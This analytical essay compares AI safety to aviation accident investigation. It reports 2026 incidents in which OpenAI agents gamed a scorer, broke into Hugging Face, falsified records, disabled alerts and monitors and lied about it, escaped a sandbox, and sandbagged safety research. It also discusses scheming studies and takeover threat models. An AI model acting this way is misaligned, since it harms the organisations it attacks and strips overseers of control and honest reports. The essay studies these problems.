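Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's defence that it had regarded the wiki incident as similar to misbehaviour it had already made public, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such incidents. Both points have some truth, but an industry in which a company can know about 17,000 unauthorised posts and reasonably wonder whether to mention them is far from aviation's routine reporting of failures. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

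Like OpenAI, its rival Anthropic was late to discover what its models had done. It disclosed on 30 July that they had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging at least 80 incidents, including intrusions into Australian government websites. Inc. Russia reported that most of the cases in which OpenAI had notified an affected organisation had never become public. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

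### Explaining them

Investigators of the July incident had something close to a flight recorder. Such models write out their reasoning as they work, in a text called the chain of thought, and OpenAI had kept it. The company invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board.

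They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Much of the trouble began with impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that nobody could complete 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks in the intended way. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they assumed an automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

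OpenAI's scorer made no such check. Many agents already had the answer that would have passed, but they kept breaking into another company's servers for days, which did not raise their scores.

OpenAI's own analysis supports the same conclusion and lists four causes: agents cheated to earn a reward, persisted with tasks they could not complete, communicated without permission and took on goals from one another. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. During one training run that contributed to the main model, the training process rewarded attempts to probe beyond the permitted limits, and these attempts became more common.

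The messages also show how easily one agent could influence another. One agent stopped because the attack was outside its task, then resumed when a second agent posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the attacker "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously.

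This is a good accident explanation because it identifies conditions that a developer can change, such as impossible tasks and rewards for cheating, and because the outside investigators and OpenAI broadly agree on it. Its weaknesses come from how the outside investigation was set up. OpenAI chose the period it covered, which ended on 13 July, and agreed the questions in advance. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, though the investigators wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They spent six days on the premises and could not run the main model.

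They also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators at Farnborough, by contrast, interpreted the Comet wreckage themselves. Wijk and colleagues caught the agents making errors and admitted that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

The agreement did not cover several questions that crash investigators would ask, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. METR thinks a full investigation should answer such questions and might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. In November OpenAI gave METR and three other organisations longer-term access to its laboratories, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. This is an improvement, but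 the access still depends on contracts with OpenAI, whereas air accident investigators do not need an invitation from the airline.

Later failures have been harder to explain. On 3 October an agent that had earlier been told not to send chat messages took this as a reason to switch off alerts to OpenAI's security team. Three days later OpenAI found that another agent had removed its own monitor while adapting a program, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI admitted that it had no "satisfying explanation" (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). One possibility it raised was that the agents pushed too hard to finish the job, which it calls benign over-persistence (The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

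A stranger case followed in November. OpenAI's researchers noticed that the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, added needless steps and abandoned working solutions when it worked on safety research. They tested it on matched coding tasks. Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria when the tasks were presented as safety research and 16 per cent when they were presented as work on improving capabilities, according to passages quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of the original sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors raised no alarm.

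Marcus Williams, quoted in the same article, had no evidence that Astra was acting strategically. He thought it more likely that the model treated the tasks as suspicious without openly refusing them. The experiment shows that the wording of a task changed the result but not why, and the chain of thought, where investigators would usually look for a reason, was mostly blank. OpenAI also found that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better in some tests at evading monitors that read the chain of thought. If that continues, investigators will lose their equivalent of a flight recorder when they need it most.

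### Correcting them in time

OpenAI's response in early July resembled the treatment of the Comet in early 1954, when passenger flights resumed before anyone knew why it had crashed. OpenAI closed the routes it had found but resumed testing on 7 July before it understood what the agents' message board meant, and the agents had a new board the next day.

The changes after the Hugging Face attack went deeper. OpenAI:

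- isolated its sandboxes more strictly and limited their connections;
- required monitoring of the chain of thought in all training and testing that lets its stronger models use tools;
- told staff to halt a run after the most serious alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false;
- began rewarding models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

OpenAI had some evidence that such measures would help. In a test built after the incident, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Both results concern a failure the company had already studied closely, and it had tuned the monitors it used in the investigation to find that kind of behaviour.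 De Havilland could similarly have claimed in 1955 that changes to its aircraft's windows would help prevent a failure it had already studied.

On the weekend of 19–20 September, an OpenAI model in training got onto the internet from its sandbox. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that the improvements made since July had not been enough. Monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported that it took two and a half hours for anyone to stop the model.

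Cutting the time to an alert from eight days to 15 minutes is the kind of progress we would expect if the aviation argument is right. People find faults like a failed shutdown only through accidents, and this accident did little harm. Monitors were then disabled in October. In November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that one research model had tried to get round its network limits and another had tried to deceive AI graders with fake notes.

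Nobody can tell from these cases whether the failures are becoming more or less frequent. The claim that aviation has become safer rests on deaths per passenger boarding. No published figures show how many AI agents ran, for how long and with what access, so even a reliable count of incidents couldn't be converted into a rate. The count could rise because agents are getting worse, because companies are running more of them or because people have started looking for failures.

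Comet cabins failed one at a time, but copies of an AI model share their flaws from the first day, so many can fail at once. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the July tests. Of the 533 active on the message board while the attack spread, over 90 per cent quickly joined it. Copies can also be withdrawn together if they are still on the developer's own computers. OpenAI shut away the main model's weights after the incident, which was much easier than refitting a fleet of aircraft.

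### Whether the next failure will resemble the last

Some of the 2026 failures resemble one another. In July, September and October, agents pursued a task past limits that their developers had set, sometimes after finding an interpretation of their instructions that seemed to allow it. If the same tendency caused all three, training that rewards a model for stopping should also help with the next case. Astra's weak work on safety research doesn't fit this pattern, and it was a new fault that did not show up in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

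A more basic difficulty is that models can, at least sometimes, detect when they are being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, studied this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult written rules against covert action before acting. They then counted covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user, across 26 evaluations that differed from the training.

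| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

A thirtyfold drop in covert action on unfamiliar tests is strong evidence that developers can repair this kind of behaviour and that the repair carries over to new situations. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers showed that this recognition made covert action rarer and its absence made it more common, so they could not tell how much of the improvement would last in ordinary use. The scenarios were also artificial, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

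The problem has persisted as models have improved. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, according to OpenAI's safety documentation as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A good score therefore means less than it did two years ago, because more of it may come from the model recognising the test. De Havilland's engineers had a similar problem without knowing it, since their own pressure test had strengthened the cabin section. Farnborough could easily design a better test once it understood this, whereas designing a test that a model can't recognise gets harder with each more capable generation.

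### A machine that adapts to its inspectors

Critics of the aviation comparison think it fails because an AI system, unlike an aircraft, might behave differently when it is being inspected. Suppose aircraft could fly safely until people trusted them with every passenger in the world, and then all crash on the same day. Decades of safe flights would not show that the aircraft could be trusted. Testing could even make matters worse, because engineers would remove the faults that tests revealed and leave the hidden ones.

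The reply is that AI's critics assume what they need to show, which is that an AI system would behave in a way no aircraft does. LeCun told TIME that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate, and gave orangutans as an example of clever animals with no interest in ruling others. The July incident gives him some support. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, despite their efforts to falsify records. The worst example the investigators found was a harmful change to some software, submitted with a misleading description. Nothing in the transcripts resembles a plan to wait for years and then take over.

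The transcripts do show agents adapting to an inspector, in this case the automatic scorer. At least a fifth of the agents in the sample expressed interest in altering the record of their actions, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts agents successfully tried out a way to do so on a small scale. The agents were trying to pass a test. Even without ambition, a system can make its test results unreliable if it has some ability to tell what the test rewards and was rewarded in training for using that ability.

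Ordinary machines with no goals of their own have also behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced the pollutants in the exhaust until the test ended. The cars passed for years, until researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the open road. People wrote that deception into the software, but in an AI system it could arise from training without anyone intending it. Either way, the reply to the critics rebuts the claim that AI is secretly plotting but does not resolve the narrower doubt about testing.

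The Volkswagen case also suggests that developers can address this problem by comparing how a system behaves in tests with how it behaves in ordinary work. OpenAI found Astra's poor performance on safety research in roughly this way, when researchers noticed something odd in their daily use of the model and then built an experiment to measure it. The method works only if the system misbehaves in ordinary use at least once, in a way that people can detect and recover from. Volkswagen's diesel emissions met that condition, and so has every known AI failure of 2026.

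## The argument that there is only one chance

Eliezer Yudkowsky's one-chance argument is about the first AI failure that would leave no one alive to study it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. In June 2022 he published his "List of Lethalities", a long and openly exasperated set of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. The one-chance argument is the third item.

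Yudkowsky wrote there that alignment has to work on the first critical try, when a system first becomes capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. One of his examples is a system that could design microscopic machinery and pay someone over the internet to put the ingredients together. Developers can "gather all sorts of information" from weaker systems beforehand, but they can't learn from an error with a stronger one if it kills them. He thought most of the danger came from not being able to try again. If humanity could go back four years each time it failed and start again, he expected it to find out within a century which ideas worked.

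His claim is about whether people can align a superintelligence with present methods, in the time they have and without retries. He doesn't claim that alignment is impossible, and wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He doesn't ask for perfection either, and said he would accept a system that did its job with a less than even chance of killing a billion people.

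### From safe experiments to dangerous systems

The argument is that developers can safely test a system only if it couldn't kill everyone however badly the test went, so all their evidence comes from systems too weak to do that. From this evidence they develop a theory, or at least a set of training methods, which they then have to apply to a system that could kill everyone. If the methods fail on that system, nobody survives to correct them.

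Developers might try to avoid the problem by never building the stronger system. Yudkowsky answered in 2022 that someone else would build it. He guessed that two years after the first group became able to destroy the world, five more would be able to. A system that is safe only because it is weak wouldn't stop those groups. The argument therefore assumes that people won't agree to stop, or won't be able to enforce an agreement.

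The argument also assumes that safe and dangerous systems differ in a way that matters. Yudkowsky returned to this point in his 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He argues that a weak system that reasons correctly will realise it can't overpower humanity, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if it could. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. They might return the ten dollars and steal the billion without having changed, because only the billion is worth stealing. In another example, philosophers choose a future dictator by watching how a boy behaves, but the boy knows that they are watching and that adults can still punish him.

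These comparisons explain why a test could mislead, but they don't show that AI systems will reason like thieves. Someone who steals a billion dollars already wanted the money. The claim that training will produce a system that wants power, or wants something power would help it get, needs a separate argument, which Yudkowsky makes elsewhere in his list.

### The Maginot Line

The essay's main examples are two Mars probes that NASA lost, Viking 1 and Mars Observer, and the Maginot Line. France began building this chain of border fortifications in 1929, using the lessons of the First World War. It left gaps, including one at the Ardennes forest. French planners thought a German army would need at least three days to cross the forest, and more probably a week, which would give France time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through faster than that, with aircraft protecting them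 from French bombers, and France fell.

Yudkowsky imagines a French official in 1929 who denies that France has only one chance, because French and German soldiers will clash many times and the country won't fall when the first French soldier does. The official commits the fallacy of composition, which is to assume that a whole must have some property because its parts have it. France could survive losing many battles but not losing the war. In Yudkowsky's commercial example, the founders of a shoe company can design a bad shoe and try again, but they usually get only one attempt at the company because the money runs out.

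AI developers likewise run thousands of experiments and recover from nearly all their mistakes, but that doesn't show they could recover from one that let a superintelligence take control. A long record of small, survivable failures therefore doesn't refute the one-chance argument.

The imaginary official also says that the invasion will be gradual, with one battalion crossing the border after another. Yudkowsky replies that France still won't have time to study the first battalion and rebuild its defences before the next arrives. Gradual change helps only if people can respond faster than the danger grows. A reader accepted this but doubted that it applied to AI. The reader pointed out that fortifications take years to build and an invasion takes days, but an AI disaster might develop slowly enough for governments to ban the training of advanced models partway through. The French example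 doesn't show how fast an AI disaster would develop.

Another reader objected to the history, citing military historians who say the Maginot Line was meant to push a German attack into Belgium, not to stop Germany by itself. The French army could then meet the attack there in one decisive battle instead of years of attrition. The Line did divert the attack, but the army lost the battle. Someone replied that French war games had exposed the weakness in the Ardennes and that the high command had dismissed it. Yudkowsky's point still holds, because France lost the war through an error it discovered too late, but the error was more in the wider plan than in the forts.

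France also recovered, because its allies were still fighting and liberated it in 1944. In Bostrom's terms, the defeat was endurable for the world, although final for the government that suffered it. If a superintelligence defeated all of humanity, there would be no allies left to liberate it.

The example is also awkward because Germany had only one chance too, and its plan worked. Wars can end in stalemate, but often one side wins despite having no second chance. In a one-off contest between evenly matched sides, each has about an even chance of winning, so having only one attempt doesn't mean a side will probably fail.

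Readers then asked whether a misaligned AI would also have only one chance at taking over. Some thought it would have several, since people might not notice a failed attempt, such as a pathogen that turned out to be harmless. Others thought that catching an AI in the act would make every later attempt harder. One reader thought an AI would need only one chance, just as an adult needs only one game to beat a baby at chess. That comparison assumes the AI is vastly more capable than people, which may not be true of the first system to try.

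### Four claims that people run together

"We only get one chance" can mean at least four things:

1. **Finality.** A bad enough failure would be permanent.
2. **A definite first critical try.** At some point, a particular system or group of systems first becomes able to disempower humanity.
3. **Little learning beforehand.** Work on weaker systems won't teach people enough about that first critical try.
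4. **Probable failure.** The attempt will probably go wrong.

Finality doesn't imply any of the others, and it holds only for some failures of alignment. A system may cheat on its tasks or misunderstand them without seeking power, and people may survive the damage, as they did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. One reader of the 2026 essay therefore thought a central question was how often a misaligned system would be a schemer, meaning one that pretends to be aligned to gain power later.

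Suppose a large asteroid is heading for Earth. Its impact would be final, but if it is still ten years away, engineers can send a mission, see why it missed and send another before the asteroid arrives. If their only defence is a shield close to Earth, they can't find out whether it works until the asteroid arrives, so the shield is a critical try. A reader who discussed this case suggested calling a try critical when making it is likely to prevent further tries. Launching a superintelligence might fit that definition, because it could stop anyone from launching another.

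The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a bottle of water to show that having only one chance doesn't make failure likely. Someone who buys a bottle and takes a sip is relying on the water not being poisoned, and couldn't learn from being wrong. Every first sip is therefore a first critical try, but nobody worries about it because the water is almost certainly safe. Carlsmith also points out that if people never want a disaster to happen, they have to avoid it on the first occasion and on every later one. This is true of any such disaster, however unlikely.

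A critical try can also come after much learning. Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing, which worked the first time because engineers had practised under similar conditions where less was at stake. He thinks the real worry about AI is that people might not be able to practise like this. He still expects people to learn from failures that don't end in catastrophe, and perhaps from catching an AI that is trying to take over.

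Having little chance to learn from mistakes doesn't make failure probable either. Carlsmith imagines scientists who plan a small experiment near a supervolcano. On ambiguous evidence, they give it a 10 per cent chance of setting off an eruption that would kill everyone. The experiment may in fact be harmless however they carry it out, in which case they wouldn't need to "get it right", though they would still be reckless to go ahead. AI might be similar if training doesn't produce schemers by default. Developers who didn't know that would still be taking a serious risk, but the risk would come from their ignorance, and their skill at alignment might make no difference to the result.

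Anyone who argues from one chance to probable disaster therefore needs evidence for each step, because a disaster can be final without being likely. Optimists who show that people can run experiments still need to show that people will learn enough from them.

### When could an AI take over?

Carlsmith makes the idea of a first critical try more precise by asking when AI systems would have a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which an attempt to take over would succeed. Until then, people are safe from a takeover because no AI could carry one out, but afterwards their safety depends on how the AIs choose to act. He distinguishes four ways AIs could reach this position, and each calls for different precautions.

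| Kind of advantage | What it means | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single AI |
| Coordinated | Several AIs could take over together, and are able to coordinate | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and deny them ways to coordinate |
| Short-term correlated | Many AIs seeking power separately, within a short period, would disempower humanity | Keep the ability to recover even if many AIs misbehave at about the same time |
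| Long-term correlated | The same, but over a long period | Notice and correct each case before the next one adds to it |

Carlsmith thinks that people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over, and that they have a reasonable prospect of succeeding if power stays spread out and defences keep improving. But they may need other AIs for defence, such as a superintelligent security system to stop a superintelligent hacker. The AIs that guard against each other could then become strong enough to take over together.

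To take over together, the AIs would also have to communicate and agree on a plan. Developers could try to keep them apart, though Carlsmith expects this to be hard once the AIs are highly superintelligent. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that it is already hard, because OpenAI's agents built a message board even though OpenAI meant them to work alone.

Separating the AIs wouldn't remove the danger of short-term correlated attempts to seize power, because in those cases the AIs act without coordinating. A war or natural disaster might weaken human institutions and give many AIs a reason to seize power at about the same time, or one AI's open rebellion might prompt the rest to join in. If the same attempts happened months apart, people would have a better chance of dealing with each one.

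Yudkowsky objects that a plan for balancing AIs against each other might itself fail, and that nobody could then try another. He also expects superintelligent AIs to make an agreement among themselves that leaves humans out. His first point is logically sound, because a safeguard doesn't make its own failure survivable. But a plan that made a takeover much less likely would still be worth having, and his reply gives no reason to think otherwise.

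The critical try may also have no clear starting point. Carlsmith notes that an AI's chance of success can fall anywhere between zero and one, so developers might build a series of systems, each a little more likely to succeed than the last, without knowing when they had built the first one that could. A reader of his analysis added that people could lose control before any AI had a decisive advantage, for example if they handed more and more research to AI and were then unable or unwilling to stop when it went badly.

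### First try or last try

Some critics think "first try" is the wrong description. They argue that the first general-purpose AI systems have already been built and were far too weak to disempower anyone. Developers will make many more attempts at alignment before they build a system stronger than humanity, and they will learn something from each attempt that applies to the next. On this view, a system that disempowered humanity, if one ever did, would be the last try. It might not even be "humanity's try", since earlier AIs would probably have helped to build it.

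The critics are right that developers will have some experience before they reach superintelligence, but calling it the last try doesn't show that the experience will be useful. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, suggested a way around the dispute in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay. In his account, a try is critical if failure would be unacceptable, and the more it differs from everything before it, the more it counts as a first try. The first rocket to reach orbit was very much a first try, while a flight taking astronauts to a space station is hardly one if ten identical capsules have already made the trip safely.

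Kokotajlo expects the critical AI system to differ from earlier ones in ways that matter. Developers usually change several parts of the design and training at once. The system may also be able to tell a real opportunity to seize power from a staged one, as some current models can tell when they are being tested. A large group of AIs doing research and arguing with one another will also come across ideas that no test exposed them to, and these might change their goals.

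He also expects several first critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next, and an aligned generation could still produce a misaligned successor. These tries would end only when the AIs had worked out a method of alignment that held for all later generations. If the only problems were a single such try and the usual optimism of people who run large projects, he would put the chance of success at about two-thirds. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (2/3)², or about 56 per cent. He suggested an 80 or 90 per cent chance of failure if the companies carry on as they are, because AI is poorly understood, the companies are secretive and, above all, they are racing each other. His estimates are rough guesses, and he puts the overall danger lower because governments might step in.

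Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts that there will be a sharp change. The article reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI weak enough to test safely operates in a different regime from one that could kill everyone. Kraus thinks they don't explain why they expect the change to be so sharp. If it isn't, developers could keep using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

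The differences Kokotajlo points to partly answer Kraus, but they only give reasons to expect some change and don't show how large it will be. Even if capability rises smoothly, whether developers get a warning depends largely on whether misaligned systems act too early. If some of them try to deceive people or escape while they are still bad at it, developers will catch them and learn from them. But a system that waited until it was likely to succeed might give no warning, even if progress were slow.

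People also disagree about whether progress will be slow. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is known for expecting a gradual transition, meaning that the world economy will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. But a commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* who had recently talked to him reported that he had come to think this only 40 per cent likely. This is a second-hand account of a private conversation, but it suggests that gradual progress is not a safe assumption even for people on his side of the argument.

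### "Enough" or "anything"

Christiano wrote the best-known reply to Yudkowsky's 2022 list, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. In it, he accused Yudkowsky of moving back and forth between two claims. He accepted the first, that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but rejected the second, that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He agreed that solving a scientific problem without experiments would be incredibly hard, but he didn't think AI researchers were in that position.

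Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, had privately written a similar list of disagreements. He thought that people who spoke of a first critical try played down how much could be learned from tries that weren't critical. He also expected some AI systems to attempt deception before they were good at it, which would give developers chances to improve their methods.

The argument resumed in 2026 in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Yudkowsky had complained, at length and with some abuse, that people in AI safety deliberately misunderstood him. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, then collected remarks by Christiano, Marks, Carlsmith and others as examples of people who had missed the point. Another commenter was surprised, because the people quoted seemed to accept that there would be a critical try but disagreed with Yudkowsky about how much of what people learn beforehand would transfer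 to it. The commenter called this a quantitative dispute and thought the essay gave no way to settle it.

Yudkowsky's defenders answered that the question had always been whether people would learn *enough*, not whether they would learn anything. One compared it to an artist's question about whether she will sell enough paintings to pay the rent. Telling her that sales bring in money doesn't answer that question.

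The defenders are right about the wording. Yudkowsky allows in the third item of the 2022 list that developers can learn from weaker systems, and in 2026 he denied ever having wanted to align AI by pure theory. But Christiano had some reason for his complaint. One commenter reread the list and found Yudkowsky so negative about experiments on weaker systems that Christiano's summary was only a mild exaggeration. The commenter also thought Marks had described the list accurately.

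But if the question is whether people will learn enough, the claim that "we only get one chance" can't answer it. To support his view that they won't, Yudkowsky needs his other arguments about how AI systems develop goals and how those goals change as the systems become more capable. Some of his defenders acknowledged this, and said the essay was meant to establish only that the attempt is critical.

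During the exchange, Marks restated his view that there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, so he agrees that there will be critical tries. But he thinks people can substantially change the odds by preparing with weaker systems, which includes studying and controlling those systems, strengthening the world's defences and using AI to do useful safety research. How much this preparation helps depends on how long people have, how seriously they take the work and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. He complains that Yudkowsky often explains how such work could fail without engaging with the best reasons to expect it to succeed.

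Using AI for safety research is perhaps the most contested of these. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI capable of solving alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell its good solutions from its bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system that is clever enough to contribute useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone. Both sides could be right about different parts of the work, since an AI might help greatly with experiments that people can check but much less with judging whether the results will hold for a superintelligence.

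### How much has to transfer

A simple calculation shows why the amount of transfer matters so much. Suppose that with no preparation, the first critical try would have a 40 per cent chance of a fatal failure. Let *v* be the share of that risk whose causes show up in weaker systems, where developers fix them in a way that still works later. The remaining risk is:

0.4 × (1 − *v*)

The risk falls to 4 per cent if *v* is 0.9, but only to 20 per cent if *v* is 0.5. Two people could therefore agree that failure would be final, that there will be a critical try and that the risk starts at 40 per cent, yet one could put the remaining risk five times as high as the other. The table also includes a higher starting risk, for people closer to Yudkowsky's pessimism, and a case with five independent critical tries, for people who expect several, as Kokotajlo does.

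| Share fixed beforehand (*v*) | One try, starting at 40% | One try, starting at 90% | At least one failure in five tries, each starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 90% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 45% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 9% | 18% |
| 0.99 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2% |

Even someone who starts at 90 per cent should expect to survive a single try if *v* is 0.9, while someone who starts at 40 per cent should expect disaster over five tries if *v* is only 0.5. The starting figure matters, but in this range the two sides disagree mainly about *v*.

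In 2022 Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect a low value of *v*. He thought that many problems would first appear in highly capable systems, so developers who wanted to study them early would have to foresee them, produce them deliberately in a weaker system and find solutions that still worked in the stronger one. If developers succeed at each step for 80 per cent of the risk that reaches it, *v* is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and a starting risk of 40 per cent falls only to about 20 per cent.

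Some problems can't show up early because the weaker machine doesn't need the missing part. An engineer in 1765 who had built only steam pumps would have had no experience with brakes, because a pump stays in one place, but the first steam carriage would have needed them at once.

Supporters of preparation can reply that developers don't have to foresee every problem. Many faults appear without anyone looking for them, as they did throughout 2026, and one good method may fix several. Better tools for examining the inside of a model might also let developers find a dangerous plan before the system acts on it. In the discussion of the 2026 essay, one pessimist said much of their remaining hope lay in such tools, because the tools could turn a critical failure into an ordinary one.

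Counting repaired faults would be the wrong way to estimate *v*, however, because *v* is a share of the risk, and a few faults may account for most of that risk. Developers could fix 95 of 100 faults and still have a low *v* if the other five appear only when a system is able to win. The formula also assumes that preparation can't do harm. France's preparations made its commanders more confident in a plan that failed, and successful tests could similarly persuade a company to launch a system it would otherwise have held back.

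Developers can get some evidence about *v* by checking how well lessons from one model hold for the next. The evidence so far is mixed. Training against covert behaviour carried over well to unfamiliar tests, but GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research was a new fault. More comparisons like these would improve the estimate, but they would all be between systems that couldn't take over, and the critical step is to the first system that could.

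A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay illustrated the difficulty with the old fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. If a bomb of a certain size might do this, first testing bombs a tenth and then a fifth as large doesn't make the full-sized test any safer. Physicists addressed the fear with calculations based on what they knew about nuclear reactions. Nobody yet knows how to do an equivalent calculation for an AI system's goals.

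## How often difficult projects work on the first attempt

People who can't calculate whether something will work can look at how often similar things have worked. Yudkowsky and Soares use this kind of evidence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Adler's review of the book, they describe several "curses" that have befallen projects such as space probes and nuclear reactors, and they think alignment suffers from the same ones. Space launches are a good first example because people have counted them.

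### First launches and missions to Mars

After SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, crashed into the Pacific in March 2006, many people remarked that most new rockets fail on their first flight. The Space Review, an online journal, checked this against the first orbital attempt of each family of launch vehicles. It found 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures, so slightly more than half succeeded.

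Critics objected to the count for opposite reasons. According to one reply in The Space Review, it mixed rockets built from scratch, like the Falcon 1, with rockets adapted from earlier vehicles, which have an easier start. According to another article there, it is unfair to judge modern rockets by the earliest launches, when practically nobody knew how to build a space rocket.

Seradata's *Analysis and Data* deals with both objections by counting only brand-new rockets since 1990. Half of their first flights failed, but only 3 of the 10 first flights since 2000 did. Seradata took this as a sign of improvement, although 3 failures in 10 flights are consistent with a true failure rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. Second flights failed 30 per cent of the time, so one flight often wasn't enough to reveal every fault. The Aerospace Corporation found that 7 of 11 small launch vehicles succeeded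 on their first flight. For comparison, Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* covers all rockets, most of them well tested.

| Count | What it includes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| The Space Review | First orbital attempt of each family, to early 2006 | 21 of 48, plus 2 partial successes |
| Seradata | First flights of brand-new rockets since 1990 | 50% |
| Seradata | The same, since 2000 | 3 of 10 |
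| The Aerospace Corporation | First flights of small launch vehicles | 4 of 11 |
| Slingshot | All orbital launches in 2024 | 8 of 259 (3%) |

These figures depend on what counts as success. In March 2025 a new German rocket, Spectrum, flew for 30 seconds and fell back to Earth in flames. The company's chief executive called the flight "a great success", which Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* reported sceptically. Jonathan's Space Report's *Launch Vehicle Statistics* (2012) is much stricter. It scores each launch from 0 to 1 and treats 0.75 or less as a failure, so a rocket that leaves its satellite in a usable but wrong orbit counts as a failure.

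The counts also leave out rockets that their builders abandoned before launch. First-flight failure rates depend on how much risk people will accept as well as how hard rockets are to build. A company that can afford to lose a rocket may prefer to launch early and learn from the crash. One comment on *The rocket alignment problem part 2* put the chance that SpaceX's Starship would fail on its first flight well above 90 per cent. SpaceX launched it anyway, and it blew up. NASA, by contrast, put two astronauts aboard the Space Shuttle for its first flight into orbit in 1981, and they came home safely.

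People often say that about half of all Mars missions have failed. BBC's *How many Mars missions have been successful?* explains why the true figure is hard to determine. The British lander Beagle 2 went silent in 2003 and seemed lost, but years later images from orbit showed that it had reached the surface intact. Astronomy's *Mars missions* (2016) counted 42 missions, of which fewer than half reached their objective and returned significant data. Statista's *Mars*, based on NASA's own log in late 2018, put the failure rate at 40 per cent. So few missions flew between the two counts that most of the gap must come from different definitions of success.

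The average also combines very different national records. According to The Space Report's *Mars Missions*, NASA had succeeded with 16 of its 22 missions by then, whereas the first nine Soviet attempts all failed. Results also improved over time, and all six missions of the 2000s in Astronomy's chart outlasted their planned lives. Nobody could repair a Mars probe in person, but its builders survived to build the next one, so the Mars record is evidence that builders can learn from failures as well as that a single attempt is hard to get right.

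### How NASA lost two Mars probes

Yudkowsky uses Viking 1 to show that a mistake can destroy the means of correcting mistakes. The lander touched down in July 1976, and NASA (1983) had expected to keep receiving its data until 1994. Its batteries were ageing, so in November 1982 engineers sent new instructions for charging them. According to AMSAT, an amateur satellite organisation, the lander stored the instructions in temporary memory, checked them for errors and found none. Controllers then told it to start using them, and contact stopped.

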